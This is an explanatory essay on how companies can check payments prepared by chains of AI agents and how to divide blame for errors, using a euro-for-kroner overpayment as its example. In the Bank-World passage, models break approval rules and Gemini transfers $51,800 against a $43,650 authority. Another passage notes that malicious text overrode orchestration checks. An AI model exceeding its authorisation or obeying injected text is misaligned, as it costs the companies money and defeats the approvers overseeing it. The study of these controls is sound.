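The first term is what two independent checkers would both miss, and the second is the effect of the correlation. Suppose 1,000 wrong payments reach two checking agents, one of which misses 10% and the other 5%. The better agent alone would let 50 through.

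| Correlation between the agents' misses | Wrong payments that pass both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0, independent | 5 |
| 0.26, as for Gorbett and colleagues' mixed families | 22 |
| 0.36, as for their models from the same family | 29 |
| 0.39, as for Kohli's nine models | 31 |
| 0.69, the highest possible with these error rates | 50 |

A second agent reduces the 50 undetected payments to 5 if its errors are independent of the first agent's, but only to 29 if the correlation is 0.36. At the maximum correlation, it doesn't reduce them at all. The correlations in the middle rows come from tasks where the models made many more errors, so they are only a rough guide to payments.

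Gorbett and colleagues also found that a second model disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes. It agreed with the rest, so those mistakes would have appeared to be confirmed.

Adding more agents can't remove a weakness they all share. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 wrong payments contain a fault that every agent misses, and each agent independently catches 90% of the rest. One agent would let 127 through, two would let about 40 through, and three about 31. A fourth would make almost no difference, because it would miss the same 30.

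A company can look for shared weaknesses by giving both agents test invoices with known mistakes and counting the mistakes that neither catches. If it doesn't know the correct answers, it can use a method from Gorbett and colleagues and ask each agent about a statement and its opposite, such as "this invoice is in euros" and "this invoice is not in euros". If both agents accept both statements, they share an error. But the method misses shared errors when both agents accept the false statement and reject the true one, so it wouldn't reveal that both agents always assume invoices are in euros.

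### Why each system can pass its review

Companies usually test separation of duties by reviewing what each person or program is allowed to do in each system. Acciarri and Sullivan, the PwC consultants, describe how a chain of agents could pass all of these reviews and still cause losses. Their scenario is hypothetical, and PwC sells advice on such problems.

In the scenario, four agents work in four business systems. The Salesforce agent closes a deal, and the Oracle agent books the revenue. The SAP agent then buys outside services to fulfil the contract, which adds costs. The Workday agent updates the salesperson's commission, sometimes moving the salesperson to a higher rate. No agent has conflicting permissions within its own system, and every access review passes. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 cases in which the commission was larger than the margin on the deal.

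Suppose a deal brings in $100,000 and appears to have a margin of $40,000. The SAP agent then buys $28,000 of outside services, which leaves $12,000. If the commission is 15% of revenue, the salesperson gets $15,000 and the company loses $3,000. Each agent has followed its own rules, but nobody has compared the commission with the final margin.

The scenario doesn't prove that AI agents create this problem, since a commission based on revenue could exceed the margin even if people did all the work. Better access rules wouldn't fix a bad commission plan either. Still, people in sales or accounting might have noticed that the deal made no money, while agents with narrow tasks wouldn't be required to check.

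Acciarri and Sullivan recommend evaluating separation of duties over the whole transaction, and the kroner payment should be evaluated this way too. An access review would correctly find that the treasury agent may not enter invoices, but it wouldn't check whether one missing currency could affect everything that agent does.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) shows how software can do part of this work. Before the agents start, its "whole-team check" lists the functions each agent can use and the routes by which one agent's output can reach another, including tools that one agent writes to and another reads. It then looks for agents that break a security rule, either by themselves or when the check includes what they receive from others. A team can therefore fail even if each agent would pass alone.

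This check finds forbidden combinations of access, but not figures that lose their meaning as they pass between agents. To find those, a company could follow a payment from the creation of the supplier to the bank reconciliation and ask at each step whether a single fault in an agent, a prompt, a login or a data source could let a wrong payment all the way through. In the kroner example, procurement's handoff is such a fault. Any developer who can edit both the maker's and the checker's instructions could introduce another.

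### Separating the proposal from the permission

One way to make a check more independent is to use ordinary software with fixed rules instead of a second model. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a design in which an agent can suggest a payment but has no power to make one. It works as follows:

1. The agent fills in a structured proposal with the recipient, the amount, the asset, the payment route and the mandate it is acting under. A mandate is the authority that the company has delegated to the agent, and it has a named human owner.
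2. A separate program with fixed rules checks the proposal against the mandate, the limits, the current policy and any approvals. It doesn't consider the agent's explanation as a reason to allow the payment.
3. The program either refuses and gives a reason code, or issues a permission for that exact proposal.
4. The software that connects to the bank checks the permission again before it sends the money, and then marks the permission as used.

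In symbols, the software executes a proposal I at time t only if

genuine(τ) and matches(τ, h(I)) and t < T and unused(τ)

Here τ is the permission, T is its expiry time, and h(I) is a digest of the proposal, like those in a hash chain. If anyone changes the recipient or the amount after the check, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails. If an agent retries a task and submits the same permission twice, the second attempt fails.

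Gong and colleagues built a prototype and compared it with two simpler versions, one in which the agent could execute transactions directly and one in which the orchestration layer checked each request before execution. The tests covered treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations.

| Version | Improper requests accepted | Proper requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution by the agent | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
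| Checks in the orchestration layer | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separate program with single-use permissions | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The orchestration layer stopped the 16 requests that exceeded a limit, involved a forbidden asset, used an expired mandate or lacked an approval. It missed eight where the recipient or payment route changed after the check, four that reused an old permission, four that relied on an outdated policy, and four where malicious text overrode the rules. Because recipients and routes can change after a check, the last check should come immediately before execution, as the SEC also concluded about Knight Capital's orders.

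The tests did not use a live language model. The researchers wrote the requests and all three versions, and the perfect score follows from the rules they built into the design. The score shows that those rules work together in the prototype, but not how often real agents would make improper requests or whether the design would withstand stolen keys or software bugs. Eight proper requests are also too few to show that the design rarely blocks legitimate payments. A system that wrongly blocked a quarter of legitimate payments would still have about a 10% chance of accepting all eight.

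Fixed rules don't share a language model's blind spots, and the design gives the checker authority because the agent can pay only through it. But the rules can be wrong, and whoever can change them can undo the separation. Gong and colleagues therefore want the same separation of duties for rule changes as for payments. The design also doesn't give the checker the independent information it needs to check the kroner payment.

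### The kroner payment under this design

Suppose the treasury agent proposes to pay the Danish supplier €184,000. The program finds that the supplier is approved, the bank account is correct, the amount is below the agent's €200,000 limit, and a manager has approved the payment. It then issues a single-use permission for exactly €184,000. The agent can't pay twice or send the money elsewhere, but the company still overpays by about €159,300.

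Including the currency in the approval wouldn't help here either. *AI-GRACE* (2026) describes a design in which a payment approval covers details such as the payee, amount, currency and execution date, and changing any of them requires a new approval. If the manager had approved 184,000 kroner and an agent had later changed the currency to euros, this rule would have stopped the payment. But in the example, the currency changes before the manager sees it, so the approval matches the payment.

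The program catches the error only if it compares the proposal with the original purchase order for 184,000 kroner. It could convert that amount to about €24,700, allow 2% for exchange rates, and permit a payment of up to about €25,200. It would then refuse the €184,000 with a reason code such as "exceeds purchase order". Gong and colleagues list several checks for treasury payments, including cash limits, approved beneficiaries and exchange-rate tolerances, but not a comparison with a purchase order, so a company would have to add one.

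The program should read the order directly from the purchasing system and compare both the amount and the currency. If it relied on the matching agent's report that the invoice "agrees with the purchase order", it would repeat that agent's mistake of comparing only the digits. It should also subtract earlier payments from the order total, or the company could pay the full amount of one order twice. For bills without a purchase order, such as rent, the company could use the contract instead.

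The acquisition memo is harder to check this way. Fixed rules could reject a revenue figure based on a single month, but they can't determine whether five is a sensible multiple.

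## Does a human approval settle who is accountable?

Fixed rules can stop some wrong payments, but companies usually also want a person to approve the large ones. In the kroner example, a manager approved the €184,000 before it left the account, which makes the manager an obvious person to blame. The approval establishes who released the money, but whether the manager should have stopped the payment depends on what they could see and how much time they had to review it.

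### The case for a named approver

The company can ask a manager afterwards what they saw and why they agreed, whereas an agent's account of its own reasoning can leave out what led to the result. The manager can also refuse to sign, and has a reason to be careful because they could lose their job. A manager who has dealt with the Danish supplier for years might remember that its bills are usually about €25,000, even if no agent has that information.

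A named approver also gives the company someone to answer for errors. Without one, each department could blame another department's agent. British rules that make senior managers in finance personally responsible have a similar purpose.

However, an approval is weaker evidence of a check than it looks. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) tells auditors that a signature on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. They should also consider the reviewer's competence and authority, the information the reviewer used, and how large a difference must be before the reviewer investigates it. A manager who approves only a batch total is much less likely to notice one wrong payment than a manager who looks at each payment.

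### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people can protect an automated system much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. When something goes wrong, the person nearest the failure takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. Another example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on the plane. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who raised the nose when they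 should have lowered it. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane. The press focused on the pilots' confusion.

Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation, because designers and managers had decided what the operators and pilots could see and do. US aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for a flight even when software does most of the flying. A company creates a similar mismatch if its policy makes the approver responsible for every payment, but three agents prepare each one and the approver sees only the result.

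Human operators don't always take the blame when an automated system causes an accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer, not the technicians. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a publicised accident, but investigators had spent months looking for the cause of the overdoses before the press reported them. A company can reduce the risk of a crumple zone by examining the handoff records before it names anyone.

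The comparison with a pilot is also imperfect, since a manager approving a batch of payments isn't in an emergency and could have opened the invoice or refused to sign. Criticizing the manager for doing neither is fair if refusing was realistic, but much less fair if the company expected the whole batch to go out before lunch and had ignored the manager's earlier complaints.

### Sixty payments in ten minutes

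Suppose the manager had ten minutes to approve the batch of 60 payments, or ten seconds for each. For every payment, the manager saw the supplier's name, the amount in euros, and the message "agrees with the purchase order". The invoice was available in another system.

If it takes 90 seconds to open an invoice and compare it with the payment, checking all 60 would take an hour and a half. In ten minutes the manager could check six. Six chosen at random would include the Danish invoice one time in ten, but the €184,000 payment may well have been among the six largest, and a careful manager would probably have checked those first.

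Accountability also depends on what the company expected the manager to know. If the manager's job was to confirm that there was enough cash and that the suppliers were genuine, the manager had no particular reason to think about the currency. If the written procedure required the approver to compare amounts with invoices, the manager had a duty to do so but not enough time to check the whole batch.

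| What the manager had | Could the manager have caught the error? | Was the approval a real check of the amount? |
|---|---|---|
| A list of payments and no access to invoices | Only from memory of earlier bills | No |
| Access to invoices, but ten minutes for 60 payments | Yes, by choosing to open that invoice | Only for the few payments the manager opened |
| Enough time, but instructions to check only the cash balance | Yes, but with no clear reason to look | Hardly |
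| The invoice next to the payment, a warning about the currency, and time to read both | Yes | Yes, if the manager could refuse |

In the last case, the manager should answer for missing the error. In the first case, the company can still ask the manager to explain the approval, but disciplining them for it would make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

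Executives who read the acquisition memo would have far more than ten seconds, but they would see "revenue $24m" without its source. The extra time would help only if they used it to ask where the figure came from.

### How well people review

No published study appears to measure how often managers catch wrong payments prepared by a chain of agents. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a close substitute, an experiment in which 248 people supervised an agent on simulated everyday tasks. In one task, the agent had to buy €10,000 with dollars and then sell $5,000 for euros. Its plan combined both transactions in one step, so it carried out only one of them.

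Of the people who could see this plan but not edit it, 80% to 89% trusted it, depending on the group. None of those who approved the agent's actions one by one got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of people who could edit the plan. The approvers all failed partly because the study's design let them correct an action but not add the missing step. But many managers have the same limitation, since they can release or hold a payment but can't change what procurement passed on.

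Human involvement sometimes lowered the success rate. On a task about setting alarms, the agent succeeded 95% of the time on its own and 75% of the time when people edited its plan, which had been correct. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so its error rates are out of date, but the finding that people trust a plausible plan may still hold.

Hurried reviews were already unreliable before AI agents. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in a debt-collection case. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor without a defence from the debtor. They found that the court should have denied the judgment in 4% of the cases because of a defect, and reduced the amount in 10%.

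They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review such cases with or without an AI assistant, which gave recommendations and quoted the relevant passages from the files. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. One requirement resembles the currency check: a creditor must not request more than the amount in its original complaint. Students with the assistant rejected 94% of the requests that broke this rule, compared with 61% for students working alone. However, each group had only 18 such reviews, and overall accuracy on this requirement hardly changed. Students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but followed some of them.

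Accountants' experience seems to affect how they handle entries that AI software flags as uncertain. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied accounting software using data from 79 small and midsize firms and a survey of 277 accountants. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even for uncertain transactions. Stanford's business school, where Choi works, reports that senior accountants stepped in more often when the software's confidence fell, while junior staff were more likely to accept entries it had flagged as uncertain.

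### Evidence from coding agents

The largest study of approvals involves computer commands rather than payments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a more informative test, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

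Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with its own automated check. The testers also had no real projects to lose, so a manager who handles the company's money may be more careful. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, while €184,000 looks like an ordinary amount. If attention falls in a similar way, a mistake in the Danish payment would be easier to miss at number 55 in the batch.

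Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the decline in attention during repeated approvals "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that repeated approvals may come from habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust, and therefore recommends stronger confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. A company should also be cautious about treating a year of approvals as proof that its agents are reliable.

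### Which payments to send to a person

An obvious response is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a three-stage approval gate in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

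The amount of a payment is a poor guide on its own to how much attention it deserves. If the company overpays a regular supplier by €5,000, it can usually deduct the excess from the next bill, but if it sends €5,000 to a bank account that a fraudster supplied, it may never get the money back. A first payment to a new account may therefore deserve more attention than a larger payment to one it has paid before. An offer to buy a company is large and hard to withdraw once the seller accepts, so a person should review the figures behind it.

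However, people don't necessarily judge approval requests better when they receive fewer of them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do and when it had to ask. They received fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task, but approved a larger share of them. Of the 148 such actions the agent carried out, users had approved 133.

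### What the approver should see

The approval screen should show an image of the invoice total, "184,000 DKK", beside the proposed payment of €184,000, so that the manager could notice the difference in a few seconds. The image should come directly from the PDF, because an agent's transcription could repeat its mistake. Uninformative approval requests are a known problem with coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that human review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

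The screen should also mark any value that an agent filled in. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) recommends showing the approver how uncertain the AI is about each field of an invoice. But the accounts-payable agent could report high confidence that the amount is in euros and still be wrong. A safer method is to have ordinary software compare the agent's input with its output and flag any currency that appears only in the output.

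Some evidence supports showing people an AI's assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways to make people think critically about AI-assisted writing. People who saw the assumptions missed the fewest errors, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with people who answered "what if" questions. Flags can also become routine. If the handoff format has no currency field, all 60 payments will carry the same warning, and the company should fix the format instead of flagging every payment.

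### Testing attention and stopping the chain

A company can measure whether its approvers pay attention by planting errors, much as Anthropic's vendor did. It could occasionally add a fake payment with the wrong currency to a batch, making sure the bank can never receive it. If managers catch 27 of 30 planted errors, the company can estimate that they catch between 73% and 98% of errors of that kind. It should tell managers that it runs such tests, and use poor results first to shorten the batches or improve the screen. If every manager misses the same error, the design is probably at fault.

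Adding approvers doesn't solve this, as Citibank found when three people shared the same misunderstanding. A single approver with the authority to stop the chain may be more useful. The manager should be able to hold one payment without delaying the other 59, send it back to procurement, and stop other Danish invoices until someone finds the cause.

The agent must also wait for the approver's answer before making the payment. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on simulated banking work, four models broke the approval rules in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they carried out the financial action. Grok never did. In one attempt, Gemini saw that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 when it had authority for only $43,650. The approver shouldn't be accountable for the extra $8,150, and a permission tied to the exact amount would have blocked the transfer.

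### The cost of checking everything

If a person spends two minutes reviewing each of a company's 10,000 monthly invoices, the reviews take about 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees. Sending only 5% to a person reduces this to about 17 hours. Waiting for approval also costs money when suppliers charge for late payment or offer discounts for early payment.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time:

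q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time to find an error that is present, R is the time to repair it before release, and c is the total loss, in minutes, from an error that gets through. Suppose finding an error takes two minutes and repairing it takes ten. For a €40 payment, an error might take 30 minutes to sort out, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of such payments are wrong. For a payment like the Danish one, an error might take 40 hours of work to sort out even if the supplier returns the money, so checking is worthwhile if more than about one payment in 1,200 is wrong.

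The formula assumes that the company knows its error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold, the company would need about 29 checked payments without an error in the first case and about 3,600 in the second. Automated checks are therefore fairly easy to justify for routine small payments, but much harder to justify for large ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

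Automated checks also have limits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food-assistance payments, assumes that AI can't flag income an applicant never disclosed, because nothing in the documents shows it. It also assumes that human reviewers correct only 80% of the real errors they review. Small errors can also add up if the same fault affects thousands of invoices. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends periodically retesting document-recognition systems on documents with known answers, and having them stop when a result is uncertain. A company could also have a person check a random sample of small payments every month.

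If software releases a €40 payment by itself, there is no approver to question. The person who approved the software's payment limit and rules should answer for that decision, so the company needs to record their name too.

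## How should responsibility be divided among business units?

Suppose investigators have complete records of the kroner payment and agree on what happened. Procurement's agent dropped the currency, the accounts-payable agent guessed euros, and treasury, with a manager's approval, released the payment without comparing it with the purchase order. Each department can truthfully say that the payment would have been correct if either of the others had done better.

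When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and prefers to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly. Braham and van Hees reply in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that it is hasty to conclude from such cases that individual responsibility falls short.

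The payment partly supports them, since good records can show what each department did. But even with a list of causes, the company still has to decide how much of the €159,300 each department should bear.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a party came to deciding an outcome by itself. If the party was a cause, its degree of responsibility is

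1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's act decided the outcome. A party that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter scores 1/6.

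If a payment needs approval from two checkers and both approve a wrong one, either could have stopped it alone, so each has a responsibility score of 1. If one approval is enough and both approve, each checker's decision would have mattered only if the other had refused, so each scores 1/2.

When the company requires both approvals, a wrong payment gets through only if both checkers miss the error. If a department made the second approval optional, its checkers' scores would halve even though more wrong payments would get through. A company therefore shouldn't base penalties on these scores.

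Chockler and Halpern suggest that responsibility scores are better used to find single points of failure. If later agents can find the currency only in the procurement agent's message, that message scores 1 for every correct payment. The company should then add another source for the currency, such as the purchase order.

### Shapley shares

Degrees of responsibility can't divide a loss, because they don't have to add up to 1. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, always adds up to the total. To apply it to the payment, an investigator imagines adding the departments' failures one at a time, in every possible order. At each step, the investigator charges any increase in the loss to the department whose failure came next. A department's share is its average charge over all the orders:

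φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of departments, v(S) is the loss if only the departments in group S had failed, and the sum covers every group that doesn't include department i.

If the overpayment needed all three failures, no money is lost until the third one is added. The failures can be added in six orders, and each department's failure comes last in two of them, so each department bears a third of the loss, or €53,100.

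The table compares the two measures when all three departments failed. Each cell lists procurement, accounts payable and treasury, in that order.

| What the overpayment needed | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| All three failures | 1, 1, 1 | €53,100, €53,100, €53,100 |
| Treasury's failure and at least one of the others | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | €26,550, €26,550, €106,200 |
| Any one of the failures | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | €53,100, €53,100, €53,100 |

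The Shapley shares are the same in the top and bottom rows, although any department could have prevented the loss alone in the top row and none could alone in the bottom row. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that a Shapley-style value compares the parties within one situation, while the degree of responsibility allows comparisons between different situations.

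A company might instead charge each department the amount it would have saved by correcting its own failure. In the top row, this would produce three charges of €159,300, or €477,900 in total. *Causal Agent Replay* shows this double counting in a synthetic test where a failure occurred only when two faults were both present. Its Shapley estimates gave the two faults nearly equal shares.

Shapley shares can take a lot of computation. In Sharma's payment simulations, dividing a loss among faults took an average of 280 replays, whereas finding the smallest sufficient set of corrections took 2.3. A company that only wants to know what to fix doesn't need shares. If it does want them, the calculation is smaller when few departments are involved, since three departments have only eight combinations of failures.

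The result also depends on how the company counts the parties. If it counted the manager separately from the treasury agent, there would be four necessary failures, and each party would bear a quarter of the loss. If the manager works in treasury, that department would then pay half instead of a third. Counting departments is therefore better than counting agents, because otherwise a department could pay more for separating a maker from a checker.

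Shapley shares are not a good measure of performance either. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic show in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) that an agent's share of the blame can rise when the agent improves and the others stay the same. The Banzhaf index, an alternative, can assign blame that adds up to more than the total loss. Their method avoids both problems but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

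### Equal causes and unequal blame

Two departments can contribute equally to a loss without being equally to blame. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) base blame on what a party believed it could change and how much the change would have cost. In their example, a committee rejects a bill that everyone wanted to pass. Two members who voted no held the same beliefs, but switching would have cost one of them 2,000 units and the other 500. The member with the higher cost gets a blame score of 0.073, and the other gets 0.120.

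In the payment example, the accounts-payable agent could have checked the currency by sending procurement a single message, whereas treasury would have needed access to another department's purchase orders to check it. Accounts payable could therefore deserve much more of the blame, even if each unit caused a third of the error.

What each party knew also matters. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten shooters have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may also consider what someone should have known, so a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning about its well-documented dangers can't use ignorance as an excuse.

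If one invoice in five is not in euros, a single guess of euros has a degree of blame of 0.2, assuming that no later check would catch the error. But the owner of the accounts-payable agent chose a policy of guessing euros, and should have expected about 20 wrong payments over 100 such invoices.

The American *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which covers negligence and other wrongs, divides a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches this process. If all three failures were necessary for the loss and the company gave accounts payable twice the weight of each of the other departments, accounts payable would bear €79,650 and the others €39,825 each. The formula doesn't supply the weights, so someone has to judge how serious each failure was.

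It may be impossible to divide blame this precisely. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, not from measurable amounts of each. Even if Cooper is right about blame, the company still has to charge the loss to some budget.

### A formula that includes the institution

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a formula that combines causation with foreseeability. They start with party p's causal contribution:

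κ(p) = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm if p's relevant decisions were neutralised)

This contribution counts only if a reasonably informed person in p's role should have foreseen the harm. The standard is objective, so that nobody can escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. The institution bears the remainder if it had the power to close the gap and failed to do so. If F(p) is 1 for foreseeable harm and 0 otherwise, the shares satisfy

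ρ(p) ∝ κ(p) × F(p) and Σ ρ(p) + ρ(institution) = 1

These conditions don't determine the institution's share, because they only require the parties' shares to be proportional to their contributions and give the institution whatever is left. A simple way to set it is to calculate Shapley shares, then transfer to the institution the share of any party that couldn't have foreseen the harm.

Suppose the shared message format has no currency field and its amount field accepts only digits. Procurement's agent then had no way to pass on "DKK", so its causal contribution is zero. The three necessary failures are now the format, accounts payable's guess, and treasury's release of the money.

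The orchestration layer team designed the format when every supplier billed in euros, and nobody told the team about the Danish contract. Treasury had no access to the invoice or the purchase order. Only accounts payable should have foreseen the error, so it bears €53,100 and the company as an institution bears €106,200.

This seems fairer than charging procurement, but it depends on several assumptions:

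- **Someone has listed the format as a possible cause.** Otherwise, an investigator might blame procurement, much as the agent-only method in Sharma's tests blamed agents for lost messages. Hu and colleagues' approach can include the format, but only if the company has recorded who maintains it.
- **Foreseeability has a yes-or-no answer.** If the format's designers had received one email about foreign suppliers, investigators might disagree about whether they should have foreseen the problem. The whole €53,100 would depend on the answer.
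- **Investigators can estimate the causal contribution.** Hu and colleagues call it a "theoretical anchor" that nobody can observe directly. Their experiments show that software can often predict from the early steps of a run that it will fail, but don't test whether the resulting shares would be accurate or fair.
- **The institution can act on its share.** The company had already lost the money, so assigning it €106,200 changes nothing unless a named person has to repair the format.

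Hu and colleagues acknowledge that parties with different interests will dispute any allocation. They recommend recording the weights openly so that people can see and challenge the value judgements behind them. The company should choose the weights before an error occurs, as with the rule for attributing errors.

Approaches to assigning blame also conflict when records are missing. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that a party should never receive more blame merely because investigators know less about its behaviour. Lando and Schweizer (2021) explain in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that American tort law can do the opposite. Once a victim proves that a defendant's negligence caused part of the harm, the defendant must provide evidence for dividing the harm or be treated as having caused all of it.

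The tort rule makes more sense for a department that controls its own logs, because the department could otherwise reduce its charge by losing them. But a company should apply the rule only to a department that had a duty to keep the missing records. Without that limit, the department could end up in the same position as the British subpostmasters.

### Whose budget should pay?

No published study appears to compare ways of charging departments for errors by AI agents, so the arguments for any rule are mostly about the incentives it creates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a principle from the economic analysis of accident law: whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost should bear the loss. If several parties could each reduce the harm, any party that bears none of the loss will probably invest too little in prevention.

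Charging the loss to the unit that owns the faulty agent gives each department a reason to test its agents. The agent has no budget, and a charge won't make it more careful. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains that liability affects an AI system only through the organisation that pays and changes its controls. The charge should therefore go to a unit that can change the agent, which may not be the unit that uses it.

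The rule also encourages departments to hide errors and argue over which agent was at fault, and attribution tools are not accurate enough to settle the argument. Another problem arises when either of two faults would cause the loss on its own, such as a dropped currency and accounts-payable software that changes every currency to euros. If the company charges only a department whose own correction would have prevented the loss, neither department pays. Lando and Schweizer show that both parties can then remain careless, because neither gains by being careful alone.

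If the company used Shapley shares and charged only careless departments, each would pay €79,650 and could avoid the charge by taking care. Lando and Schweizer prove that this rule gives the right incentives when parties act simultaneously. Agents in a chain act one after another, but departments often configure them independently beforehand, which is closer to what the proof assumes.

A company could hold the owner of the whole process responsible for errors. This gives the owner a reason to look for problems between departments, such as a missing currency field. Governance practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) want every problem to have a clear owner, but also say that overseeing every agent can be difficult. If the process owner pays for every error, the departments have less reason to be careful. The rule is also unfair to an owner who can't make procurement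 change its agent.

Holding the last checker responsible is the simplest rule to apply, and it resembles the missed-check rule that Chen and colleagues use to attribute failures. But *Causal Agent Replay* points out that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step where that action was decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly criticises arrangements that expose the person who approves the last step but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

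A checker who pays for errors but not for delays will hold too many payments. Suppose holding a payment costs the company €20 in staff time and delay, and a wrong payment costs €2,000 on average. Holding a payment is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 1%. But a checker who bears only the €2,000 has a reason to hold even payments with a 0.1% chance of error. Holding 1,000 of these would cost the company €20,000 and prevent about one €2,000 error.

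If a **central budget** pays for errors, departments have little financial reason to hide them, and the company can start recovering the money before anyone agrees on the cause. A central budget can also cover losses that no department could afford. For example, a one-third share of the $45m overvaluation in the acquisition memo would be $15m, which could exceed the business-development unit's yearly budget. However, a department that never pays for errors has less reason to spend money on preventing them.

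Dividing every loss exactly among the departments can also leave them with too little reason to prevent losses. Suppose currency errors cost €120,000 a year, and procurement could prevent them with a check that costs €60,000. The company would gain €60,000, but if three departments share the losses equally, procurement would save only €40,000 and so lose €20,000 by paying for the check.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argues that such free riding gives the person in charge the role of running incentive schemes that don't balance the budget. The finance chief could charge each careless department the full loss and keep the surplus in a central account. Procurement would then save €120,000 by paying for the check, but every department would have three times as much reason to hide an error. The finance chief would probably find it easier to order the check and pay for it centrally.

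The company could reasonably pay for losses from a central budget, then charge a limited amount to departments that failed to perform a duty they could have performed. It could reduce the charge for a department that promptly reported its own error.

### Blame-free review and personal sanctions

People who expect to be punished for an error have a reason to keep quiet about it, and they may be the only ones who know it happened. Suppose an accounts-payable clerk notices in March that a Danish supplier has received €3,000 instead of about €400. To protect the department, the clerk might ask for the money back without reporting the error. Then nobody would fix the agent before the €184,000 payment in June.

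In a blame-free review, a company investigates what happened without punishing people for what they reveal. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a safety programme run by NASA, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

Sanctions make more sense when someone knew about a danger and could easily have prevented it. If a developer switched off the currency check to meet a deadline and hid this from colleagues, a promise of no consequences would protect the behaviour the company most needs to deter. It would also be unfair to developers who missed their deadlines because they kept the check on. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argues that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused, whatever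 they did.

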